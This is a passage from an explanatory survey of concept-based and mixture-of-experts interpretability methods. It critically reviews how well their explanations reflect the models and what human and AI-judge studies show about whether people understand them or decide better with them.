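| Tree experts and a neural network | readable | 40% | 487 |
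| Tree experts and a neural network | opaque | 43% | 452 |
| Neural network alone | none | 0% | 458 |

Going from one linear formula to 20 with a readable gate reduced the error by 13%. Replacing that gate with an opaque one reduced it by a further 48%, although the experts were still linear formulas. Most of the improvement therefore came from using an opaque gate.

Ismail and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They showed 15 participants a sales forecast with an explanation and asked whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay the same if certain inputs changed. Participants were right 69% of the time with the formula of IME's chosen expert. They were right 42% of the time with an explanation of a neural network from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Guessing would give about 33%. Participants also trusted IME's explanation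 more in 87% of cases.

However, the study used IME with a readable gate, which had 1.8 to 2.8 times the neural network's error on this task, depending on the type of expert. The study therefore doesn't show that people understand the more accurate versions. It also used only examples that both models had predicted correctly, so it could not test whether the explanations help people notice mistakes.

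### Leaving the hard cases to an opaque expert

The hierarchical version of IME has two gates. The first chooses between a trained neural network and the readable experts, and the second chooses among the readable experts. A single gate would tend to choose the network too often because the network is already trained. The designer can increase coverage by raising a penalty on using the network, though this usually lowers accuracy.

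Ismail and colleagues report that about 40% of the retail cases can go to a readable expert with almost no loss of accuracy. The version that best supports this has opaque gates, 43% coverage and an error of 452. A version with readable gates and 40% coverage had an error of 487, about 6% above the neural network's. The only version with readable gates that matched the network covered just 18% of cases.

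The other 60% or so get no such explanation. Ismail and colleagues suggest using post-hoc methods for them, but expect those explanations to be less faithful. These cases are also the harder ones, because the gate sends the easy ones to the readable experts. If a bank used this design, it could give a formula to applicants with simple finances but not to those with complicated finances, who may need a reason more.

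How much accuracy the model loses with higher coverage depends on the data. When predicting FICO scores, which US lenders use to judge credit, the hierarchical version sent only 0.2% of cases to the network and had a slightly lower error than the network alone (3.29 against 3.32).

### Logical rules carved out of an opaque model

*Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a trained image classifier. Its method, called "route, interpret and repeat", first learns to predict concepts from the classifier's internal values. A selector then uses the concept scores to decide which images go to the first expert, which learns to reproduce the classifier's predictions on them. The method then retrains the classifier's last layers on what the expert could not explain, and repeats with a new selector and expert. It stops when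 the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the accuracy of the remaining network, called the residual, falls below 70%.

Suppose the first four selectors give a photograph of a horse the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. An image goes to the first expert whose selector gives it at least 0.5, so this one goes to the fourth. During training, the photograph counts towards the fourth expert with a weight of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.30, which is the probability that it passes the first three and stops there. The explanation might then be

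smelly AND hooves AND NOT stripes → horse

In one of the trained models, the fourth expert used "smelly" to identify horses, while the fifth used "long neck" and "fields". The fourth expert's rule is easy to read, but a user can't tell from a photograph whether an animal is smelly.

The expert that makes the prediction is a small neural network with a weight for each concept. To get a rule, the method keeps the concepts with the largest weights and sets the others to zero, then adds concepts back until the expert gives the same answer as before. The rule is therefore a post-hoc explanation of a small network, although the method checks for each image that the listed concepts are sufficient. When Ghosh and colleagues set the ten most important concepts to zero on the bird photographs, accuracy dropped by 53%, compared with 28% and 42% for two models with a single expert of the same kind.

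Coverage does not reflect how long the rules are. A case explained by a rule with 80 concepts counts as covered, though few people could use such a rule. With an older base network, explaining a rhinoceros auklet, a seabird, took about 80 of the 108 bird concepts on average, while with a newer one it took six. Within a single model, one expert needed 4 concepts to explain a wolf and another needed 30.

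The table compares the original classifier with the experts, measured only on the images they cover, and with the whole system, which includes the residual.

| Images and base network | Original classifier | Experts only | Coverage | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, older network | 88% | 86% | 90% | 84% |
| Birds, newer network | 92% | 91% | 95% | 90% |
| Animals, older network | 89% | 87% | 91% | 86% |
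| Animals, newer network | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |

The experts look almost as accurate as the original classifier, but they handle the easier images. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the original classifier also did badly on the images left to the residual. The last row suggests that this does not always explain the loss of accuracy. The original classifier got only about 1% of all the animal photographs wrong, so it must have been right about most of the 6% that the experts did not cover. The rounded figures imply that the residual, which gives no explanations, was right about only half of them.

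The rules helped the researchers repair a classifier that was meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds but had learned to rely on the background. It recognised 96% of waterbirds photographed on water but only 67% of those on land. The rules exposed the problem by listing "forest" as a reason for calling a waterbird a landbird. After the researchers removed background information from the classifier and trained new experts, accuracy was about 90% on both backgrounds. The new rules mention no backgrounds, but this is weaker evidence of a repair, because the method excludes any concept it cannot predict with at least 70% accuracy.

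### More formulas or different formulas

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, give a concept bottleneck model between one and five formulas that all use the same concepts. A neural network, the selector, chooses the formula from the input itself. In the linear version, each formula is a weighted sum for each class. For instance, one formula for a squirrel, with rounded weights, is

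squirrel = 4.5 grey + 1.9 paws + 2.3 solitary − 8.4 black − 5.6 hairless − 4.7 fierce − 3.8 plains − 1.7 flippers − 1.2 stripes + 0.5

A grey, solitary animal with paws and none of the other properties scores 9.2.

The symbolic version first uses small neural networks in place of formulas. A search program then looks for a short formula that reproduces each network, using only operations the user allows. These formulas replace the networks, and the model trains a little more.

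Changing the formula's form helps when the true relationship has a known shape. In one task, the model predicts a pendulum's horizontal position from its angle θ, and the correct formula is 8 sin θ + 10. The symbolic version found this formula almost exactly. Its average error was 0.33, compared with 3.04 for a linear formula and 0.14 for an opaque network. When the user allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the formula became about three times as long and less accurate, so restricting the operations to familiar ones can make an explanation harder to read.

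In theory, many linear formulas can replace one curved one. De Santis and colleagues derive a limit on the largest error of M linear formulas, for a smooth function of n concepts, that shrinks in proportion to

1 / M^(2/n)

Doubling the number of formulas reduces the limit by 75% with one concept but by only 13% with ten, so adding formulas is a slow way to make up for the wrong form.

Classification gave a different result. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Short" marks versions of the datasets from which the researchers removed most of the concepts. One column shows the accuracy when a small neural network that receives the same concepts replaces the formula.

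| Dataset | One linear formula | One small network | Two linear formulas | Five linear formulas | Five symbolic formulas | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 concepts | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Animals, short (9) | 74.2 | 74.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 97.6 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 68.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 81.7 |
| Birds, short | 54.6 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 70.9 | 81.3 |

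With nine animal concepts, replacing the linear formula with a flexible network barely improved performance, but adding a second linear formula raised it by 23 percentage points. With all 85 concepts, one formula was enough. On the bird data, no number of formulas came close to the opaque model's performance.

The form can also make results much worse. An earlier mixture that uses logical rules identified about 61% of the birds with the short list but less than 1% with the full list. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to rules that join concepts with AND, which fail if the model gets any one concept wrong. If a rule has 50 concepts and the model gets each right 95% of the time independently, all 50 are right only 8% of the time, but a weighted sum can still give the correct answer when a few are wrong.

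They measured interpretability by formula length and did not test it on people. A linear formula for all 200 bird species has about 22,400 weights, but a user checking one species needs at most 112 of them.

To test interventions, the researchers added a little noise to the inputs and corrected progressively more concepts. The symbolic version's error fell almost to zero on regression tasks. On classification, the linear version benefited most among the models whose formulas a person could inspect in full. With much heavier noise, correcting every concept did not restore the performance of a competing model that generates a new formula for every input, because the noise had also affected its formula. A mixture with a few fixed formulas limits this damage, but correcting concepts still cannot change which formula the selector chose.

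### What a formula explains when the gate is opaque

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their selector is a black box. Whether this matters depends on how much of the decision it makes. In another of their tasks, a picture shows two digits with an arithmetic sign between them, and the model must calculate the result. The digits are concepts but the sign is not. The symbolic version learned four formulas:

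a × b, a / b, a + b, a − 0.83b

If the digits are 6 and 3, the formulas give 18, 2, 9 and 3.5. The concepts are the same each time, so the answer depends entirely on the selector, which has to recognise the sign in the picture. The user can see the sign too, so little is hidden here. Because the formulas are readable, the user can also see that the last one is wrong, since it should give 3.

The results on the animal photographs are more worrying. The best accuracy with one predictor was 74.5%, which is probably close to the most that the nine concepts allow, so neither formula in the two-formula model could have done much better alone. Together they reached 97.3%. Switching from the first formula to the second must therefore have corrected the answer in about 23% of photographs or more, and switching from the second to the first must have corrected it in at least another 23% or so. In at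 least 45% of photographs, then, the two formulas gave different answers and the selector determined which one the user saw.

Suppose a seal and a walrus have the same values for all nine concepts. One formula outputs "seal" and the other "walrus", and the selector picks between them using other information in the photograph. The user sees a correct calculation from concepts that fit both animals equally well. Information has leaked through the choice of formula instead of through a concept's score. This leakage also hides a poor concept list from the designer. Cutting the list from 85 concepts to nine lowered performance by 23 points with one formula but only 0.3 with two.

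The formula still explains part of the decision. For given concept values, a model with two formulas can produce at most two answers, so the formulas rule out every other species. To find out whether the gate's choice affected the prediction, a user can run the case through all the experts and check whether they agree. If they do, the choice made no difference. The share of cases in which all the experts agree would therefore be useful to report beside coverage.

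The selectors in Ghosh and colleagues' method receive only concept scores, so other information in the image can affect the choice of expert only if it has leaked into those scores. Correcting a concept could also send the image to a different expert. But each selector is a neural network, so users can't see why it chose one rule over another. A readable gate would solve this. In IME, using one did not reduce accuracy on the 24-hour electricity forecasts, but on the retail data it raised the error by 50% with tree experts and by 93% with linear ones.

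## How people are asked to judge concept explanations

De Santis and colleagues measured interpretability by the length of a formula, which requires no participants. Researchers who involve people must decide what to ask them, and how well a model scores can depend on the question. Many ask for ratings, as Swamy and colleagues did with teachers. Others have people predict the model's output, correct its mistakes or look for its concepts in an image. A recent benchmark replaces people with other AI models.

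### Rating the concepts

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, used ratings to test PCBM-ReD, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. PCBM-ReD builds on CLIP, a trained network that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. It finds recurring patterns in CLIP's numbers for the training images, and language models propose a name for each pattern. A language model then scores each name from 1 to 10, following instructions to favour visible features that distinguish the classes and to avoid shortcuts such as backgrounds. PCBM-ReD drops names that score 6 or less, approximates each new image as a weighted sum of the remaining concepts, and predicts the class from that sum. Its accuracy averaged 87.0% on 11 tasks, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's numbers directly.

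For the survey, 39 volunteers each saw ten photographs of objects, food, actions, birds or flowers. Below each photograph were the model's prediction and its top concepts. Volunteers rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5:

- "The explanations are visually identifiable features."
- "The explanations faithfully describe the image."
- "There is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction."

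The explanations came from PCBM-ReD, a version of it without the scoring step, and LaBo, an earlier model whose concepts a language model writes without access to the training images. The full PCBM-ReD got significantly higher ratings than the other two. LaBo did better on food, perhaps because its language model lists ingredients, while a model that works from an image of a dish has difficulty describing the dish without naming it.

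Volunteers can answer the first two questions by looking. One explanation in the sample survey gave "used in medicinal teas and tinctures" as a reason for identifying a foxglove, but a photograph cannot show how a plant is used. In the second statement, "faithfully" means that the concepts accurately describe the photograph, so the statement does not test whether they reflect how the model reached its prediction.

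Volunteers had no evidence of how the model used the concepts. Although the third statement seems to be about the model, they could only judge from general knowledge whether the concepts were a sensible reason for the prediction. For example, a photograph of a lorikeet came with the concept "brightly colored plumage with green, blue, and red feathers". Volunteers would find that a good reason to call the bird a lorikeet even if the model had recognised it from the branch it was sitting on. Agreement with the third statement therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

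A concept explanation can easily seem sensible and still be wrong about how the model made its prediction. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared how well models could learn to detect scenes and the concepts that explain them. On a scale where 100 is perfect, bathrooms scored 43.3, toilets 39.9 and bathtubs 11.1. Most people would agree that a bathtub leads to the prediction "bathroom". But if bathrooms are easier for a model to detect than bathtubs, the model probably has other ways to recognise a bathroom.

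PCBM-ReD's scoring step could even raise the ratings by making explanations less informative. In Ghosh and colleagues' study of waterbirds, the concept "forest" revealed that a classifier relied on backgrounds. Gong and colleagues instruct PCBM-ReD's language model to mark such concepts down. Volunteers would then see only sensible bird parts, even though information about the background could still leak into the scores of other concepts. The volunteers also saw very little of the calculation. Gong and colleagues say they want to explain each image with a few key concepts, but their settings use at least 650 per photograph. Because they chose only photographs that the models had classified correctly, the ratings don't show how people would react to the explanation of a mistake.

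### Predicting the model and correcting its mistakes

In forward simulation, the researcher can check people's answers against the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that the experiment must withhold the model's answer, or participants could copy it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation, in which people see a prediction with its explanation and then predict the output for a changed input. Ismail and colleagues asked questions of this kind about sales forecasts.

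Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested simulation together with what people do with a model's advice. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. The simplest version was

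price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Under the first model's formula, an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet would cost $878,000, shown on screen as $900,000. Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only its predictions. A second model used eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, and again only some participants saw its formula. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose nearly all the apartments so that both models gave the same rounded price. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

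In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output. In an unplanned later analysis, people who saw the eight-input formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Seeing the formula therefore helped people predict the output only when the model was simple.

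Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates. But people who saw the two-input formula stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people given an eight-input model without its formula. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but a second experiment with lower prices did not repeat this. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

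The third experiment measured reliance in another way. Participants first estimated every price without help, then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and revises the estimate to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weights also did not differ significantly between the simplest visible model and the eight-input model without a formula.

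To test whether people notice large errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this 726-square-foot apartment at about $1.5 million. People who saw a formula corrected this price less than people who did not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction. For this apartment, people without any model made better estimates than people with one.

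Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why the formula might have done harm. People who could simulate the model had just written down its inflated price, which may have influenced their own estimate, or the formula may have distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people gave their own estimates first. It returned in the fourth, which removed the simulation step, so writing down the model's price cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants in the fourth experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the model more, and among those who saw it, there was no longer a significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. This supports the idea that the formula had distracted them.

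Many concept bottleneck models end in a similar weighted sum, so these results are relevant to them. But the number of bathrooms is given, while a concept model has to detect "striped chest" and may be wrong. The experiments also tested only lay people with one linear model. The researchers found a weakness through the formula. They noticed the high price per bathroom, then designed the apartment with three bathrooms. A visible formula can therefore help someone who studies a model carefully, even if it distracts someone who has to price twelve apartments.

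### How many concepts people can check

To find out how long a concept explanation can be, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people on Mechanical Turk to work through explanations of a scene classifier. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts. One explanation for "bedroom" had 37 terms and began

bedroom = 4.2 bed − 1.5 coffee table + 1.3 sky − 1.3 sofa − 1.0 drinking glass …

These sums were post-hoc explanations because the researchers fitted them to a trained classifier's predictions, but they had the same form as the explanations from many concept bottleneck models.

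Participants saw a photograph and ticked the concepts they could find in it. The interface calculated scores for four possible scenes from their ticks, and participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Separate groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
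|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the second row shows how often a participant's ticks gave the highest score to the scene that the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would always give that scene, so every error came from participants disagreeing with the labels about what was in the photograph. Even with eight concepts, their ticks led to the wrong scene about a third of the time. Participants who compared example photographs did almost as well in less time.

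In a second task, participants chose how long they wanted explanations to be. Charts showed them how many of the model's predictions could be reproduced by explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Longer explanations generally reproduced more. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have at most 32 concepts. They did not test recognition with longer lists, so their results don't show a sudden change at that number. Recognition dropped most between 8 and 16 concepts, and the smaller drop from 16 to 32 could be due to chance, because individual results varied widely. About 73% of participants chose 16 concepts or fewer, so the preferences would support a limit of 16 at least as well. Participants had little machine learning experience, and the researchers expect that a developer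 looking for faults might accept a longer explanation.

Real models use far more concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112, and IBD, a method that breaks a prediction down into a sum of concepts, uses 660. Ramaswamy and colleagues also mention NetDissect, which uses 1,197, but this comparison is less fair because NetDissect uses its concepts to find a label for each neuron, so nobody has to add up 1,197 terms.

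One way to stay within the limit is to build a smaller model. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* cites this research as a reason for giving its models only six concepts. This was possible because each model had to separate only two classes. The other way is to keep the large model and display only its top concepts. This makes the explanation easier to read but leaves out part of the calculation, and a study of the short list cannot measure how much the missing part mattered.

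### Replacing people with AI judges

Each new concept model needs another study with people to judge its explanations, so *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) uses a council of five AI models to score the explanations of concept bottleneck models. The judges are fairly small, openly available models that process both images and text.

To validate the council, the researchers collected human preferences. They took 100 images each from datasets of birds, everyday objects and places, and generated explanations from three concept models. Participants, mostly students, compared two explanations at a time. They saw the image, its true class, each model's prediction and up to five top concepts with their shares of the total contribution. They chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons, for 2,700 judgments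 in total.

After the researchers merged the two kinds of tie, all three participants gave the same answer on 31% of comparisons, two of the three agreed on 56%, and all three gave different answers on 12%. If each person had picked one of the three answers at random, at least two would still have agreed 78% of the time, so much of the human reference is weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

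Each AI judge sees one explanation at a time and scores it from 1 to 9. CBX-Bench adds up the five scores and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (sum of the five judges' scores − 5) / 40

For example, scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33 and give 0.70. The explanation with the higher total counts as the council's preference. The researchers also tried showing the judges two explanations side by side, as they had done with people. But swapping the order changed the preferred model in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the judge, so they rejected this method.

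The table shows how often the council's preference matched the human one. The researchers left out comparisons on which people reached no majority.

| Human judgments | Council agrees | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| Preferences and ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| Clear preferences, all three people agree | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Preferences and ties, all three people agree | 75.6% | 34.9% |

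The council clearly does better than chance, but these figures are based on only part of the 2,700 judgments. The percentages for the separate datasets imply that the 70.7% covers only 99 of the 300 images, those where people had a clear favourite in all three pairs. The 83.3% could come from as few as 24 comparisons across eight images. The researchers also chose this council from 21 combinations of judges and scales by comparing them with the same human judgments, so its agreement would probably be slightly lower on new images.

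A council may not be much better than its best member. When people had a clear preference, the best single judge agreed with them 63.3% of the time. But a single judge often gives two explanations the same score, which counts as an error in these cases, while the council's sum of five scores rarely ties. With human ties included, the best single judge agreed with people 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than the council did.

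Karadag and colleagues then used the council to rank five models, and the results differed sharply from a ranking by accuracy. On the everyday objects, V2C-CBM was the most accurate model, at 84.1%, but had the lowest explanation score, 0.37. CaBM, which derives its concepts from image captions, had the highest explanation score, 0.74, and an accuracy of 75.1%. But CaBM was not in the human study, so people never compared its explanations with the other models'. Three of the five researchers behind CBX-Bench also helped create CaBM. This overlap is a good reason to repeat the human study with CaBM included, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

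Agreement between AI judges and people also cannot reveal a bias that both share. Both are shown the true class, so both may give a low rating to the explanation of a wrong prediction, even if it correctly shows why the model failed. Both may also favor concepts that sound specific or match a textbook description of the class. AI judges may also favor phrases typical of language models, which now supply the concepts for many concept models.

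The most serious bias that people and judges share is towards plausibility, because neither can see how the model works. Even for the criterion called "Concept Faithfulness", the judges are asked whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". A leaky model that displays sensible concepts could therefore get a high score from both the council and the students, and their agreement would count as a success for the benchmark. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a top ranking does not prove that an explanation is fully faithful. They could test part of this problem by adding models with known leakage to the benchmark and checking whether those models score lower.

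## Whether concept explanations improve people's decisions

People can rate an explanation highly, or use it to predict a model's output, without making better decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested decisions directly in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In two experiments, 705 people made 6,959 classifications with different amounts of help from a concept bottleneck model. The paper is dated 23 September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat the experiments.

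### Four kinds of help

In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected people to know emails well but to disagree about concepts such as "operational tone". They expected the sparrows to be unfamiliar but concepts such as "striped chest" to be easy to check.

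They divided the participants into four groups. The unaided group had no help, and the label-only group saw only the model's prediction. The fixed-concept group saw the prediction and six concepts, each in a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. The interactive group saw the same boxes and could click on them to change a concept, and the model then recomputed its prediction.

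In both tasks, three of the six concepts suggested one class and three suggested the other. "Problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" suggested a fraudulent email, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" suggested a legitimate one. A warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides suggested a Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest suggested a Savannah sparrow.

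Each participant classified ten items and received no feedback. The researchers chose items so that the model classified eight of the ten correctly. This 80% accuracy was close to the sparrow model's 81.4% on all its test photographs, but below the email model's usual 92.3%. They also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because participants could have spotted a fraud from a suspicious address without using the concepts.

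### What the concepts added to the label

| Help from the model | Emails: people | Emails: correct | Sparrows: people | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 76% | 85 | 73% |
| Label only | 95 | 81% | 85 | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 92 | 83% | 86 | 82% |
| Label and interactive concepts | 87 | 83% | 86 | 83% |

In the email experiment, all three groups with help did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from each other, so most of the improvement came with the label alone. The concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the prediction was wrong, 68% of the fixed-concept group's answers were correct, compared with 55% in the label-only group (p = 0.047). But the interactive group saw the same concepts and did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails.

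In the sparrow experiment, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group (p = 0.016 for fixed concepts and 0.005 for interactive ones), while the label-only group did not (p = 0.51). However, neither group with concepts did significantly better than the label-only group, so the experiment does not show that concepts help more than labels alone.

The improvement came entirely from photographs that the model classified correctly. The unaided group was right on 74% of these, the label-only group on 85%, the fixed-concept group on 90% and the interactive group on 89%. When the model was wrong, the interactive group was right 60% of the time. The other results imply roughly 70% for the unaided group, 55% for the label-only group and 50% for the fixed-concept group. None of these differences was significant, but they don't support the email result, where fixed concepts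 made people better at resisting the model's mistakes.

The groups also received different instructions. Only the two concept groups read definitions of the six features and learned which class each one predicts. The other two groups saw three example photographs of each sparrow but weren't told, for example, that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow. People in the concept groups could have classified the birds from the list of features and ignored the boxes, so the list alone might have helped just as much. Giving the list to all four groups would have separated its effect from that of the model's explanation.

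### Concepts with new names

Two of the sparrow concepts had names that did not match what the model had learned. From labelled photographs, the model had learned "brown crown" (the top of the head) and "buff nape" (the back of the neck). Participants saw the first as "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers, and the second as "warm-coloured eyebrow".

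Bogani and colleagues say they revised the concept names slightly to make them easier to interpret. But "brown crown" became "crested head", so a participant who saw no tuft and switched off "crested head" was setting "brown crown" to absent. The new names may have been easier to understand, but they made the explanation less faithful.

The boxes also showed only whether the model had detected each concept, although the prediction depended on how strongly it had detected them. The instructions warned participants that the same combination of boxes could lead to different predictions. The experiments therefore tested whether this display helps people, without testing its faithfulness.

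### How people used interventions

Each participant in the interactive group saw 60 concept values, six for each item. On average, participants made 6.9 changes in the email experiment and 9.6 in the sparrow experiment. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the correct ones in the email experiment, compared with 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones in the sparrow experiment.

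People changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones, as intended, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. About a third of the group never changed anything (31 of 87 people with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). Users like these would probably gain less than in Koh and colleagues' simulated interventions.

Participants classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not, a significant difference. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues attribute the different results partly to how clear the concepts were. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts by hand, they initially agreed on 90% of the sparrow labels but only 74% of the email labels.

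Another possible reason is that correcting the email model's concepts could hardly have improved its average accuracy, even if the person correcting them understood "operational tone" perfectly. The model was right about 93% of the time when given the correct value of every concept and 92.3% of the time when it used its own concept scores. The sparrow model, by comparison, classified all 59 of its test photographs correctly with the correct concepts and 81.4% with its own scores.

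Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and users interact with the model. The evidence for the first two conditions is a comparison of only two experiments, which differed in the familiarity of the task, the clarity of the concepts and the value of a correction. An experiment with clear concepts and a familiar task would help separate the effects of these differences.

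### Leaving out people who never intervened

When the researchers left out the 30 people who never changed a sparrow concept, the interactive group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). No other comparison of overall accuracy showed a significant advantage for concepts over the label alone.

Self-selection complicates the comparison, because people who bother to change concepts may also look at the photographs more carefully, and the researchers had no way to remove less careful people from the label-only group. The published figures imply that the 30 people who never changed a concept classified about 77% of the sparrows correctly. The fixed-concept group, which used the same display, scored 82%. With only 30 people, the gap could be due to chance, but it is consistent with less careful people being less likely to intervene.

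Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement in the email experiment. Their detailed results make this argument less convincing. The exclusion raised the interactive group's odds of a correct answer from 1.15 to 1.41 times those of the label-only group in the email experiment, and from 1.39 to 1.89 times in the sparrow experiment.

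The exclusion raised the ratio by about 23% for emails and 36% for sparrows. The email result was still not significant. Since changing concepts had no measurable benefit in the email experiment, self-selection is a likely reason for the increase there. If so, it could also account for much of the increase in the sparrow experiment.

The evidence that interventions helped is somewhat better. People who changed at least one sparrow concept during the experiment were still more accurate on the photographs where they intervened than on the others, so the result is not just a difference between people who intervened and people who never did. However, they may have intervened on the photographs whose features they could see most clearly. A stronger experiment would randomly choose which photographs allow changes.

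Another exclusion may have had the opposite effect, making the benefit of concepts look smaller than it was. In the sparrow experiment, the researchers removed 196 people who failed an attention check. Of these, 130 were in the unaided group, 38 in the label-only group, 19 in the fixed-concept group and 9 in the interactive group. The people who remained in the unaided and label-only groups may have been unusually attentive. To make up the numbers, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups instead of at random. They found the same results with only the first 400 recruits, but this does not correct for the uneven exclusions.

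### Whether people and model beat the model alone

A user who accepted every prediction would have been right 80% of the time. The groups with concepts scored 82% or 83%, and the sparrow group scored 86% excluding people who never intervened. Bogani and colleagues mark the 80% on their chart but do not test whether any group's accuracy differs from it. Their statistical tests compare the groups with unaided people and with people who saw only the label.

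People can improve only slightly on the model's accuracy because they also reject some of its correct predictions. In the email experiment, participants in the fixed-concept group rejected an average of about one of the model's eight correct predictions and corrected about 1.4 of its two wrong ones. They therefore classified about 0.3 more emails correctly than they would have by always following the model.

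This balance depends on how often the model is wrong. If the email model had its usual accuracy of 92.3% and people treated correct and incorrect predictions as they did in the experiment, the fixed-concept group would classify about 85% of emails correctly, seven percentage points below the model alone. This estimate is rough, because the researchers chose some of the emails for their difficulty and people might follow a more accurate model more closely. Still, people who scored above 80% in this experiment would not necessarily do better than the model in ordinary use.

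### Confidence and trust

Participants also rated their confidence, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 for a guess to 6 for extreme confidence. The email groups did not differ significantly. In the sparrow experiment, the only significant difference was between the interactive group, with a median of 4, and the unaided group, with a median of 3. The tests compare overall confidence, so they do not show whether people were more confident when they were right.

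Trust in the model, measured with eight questions, did not differ significantly between the three groups that received help. After the researchers excluded people who never intervened, answers to one question differed significantly in both experiments. The interactive group agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, the interactive group's median was 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 for the label-only group.

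Bogani and colleagues suggest that interacting with the concepts may have reduced trust. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), an earlier experiment with 153 people, reports a similar effect. But self-selection could also explain Bogani and colleagues' result, since people who already doubted the model had more reason to change its concepts. Lower trust is also not necessarily bad when the model is wrong about a fifth of the items.

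The researchers also looked at whether wrong concepts made people reject correct predictions of the sparrow's species. In the fixed-concept group, each additional wrong concept lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 28%, while in the interactive group the odds rose slightly. The difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant by itself. This is weak evidence that wrong concepts are less likely to make people reject a correct prediction if people can correct them.

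### Blackjack players and dermatologists

Bogani and colleagues single out two papers that measured how concept explanations affect people's performance. In one, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied people playing blackjack and doctors diagnosing skin conditions.

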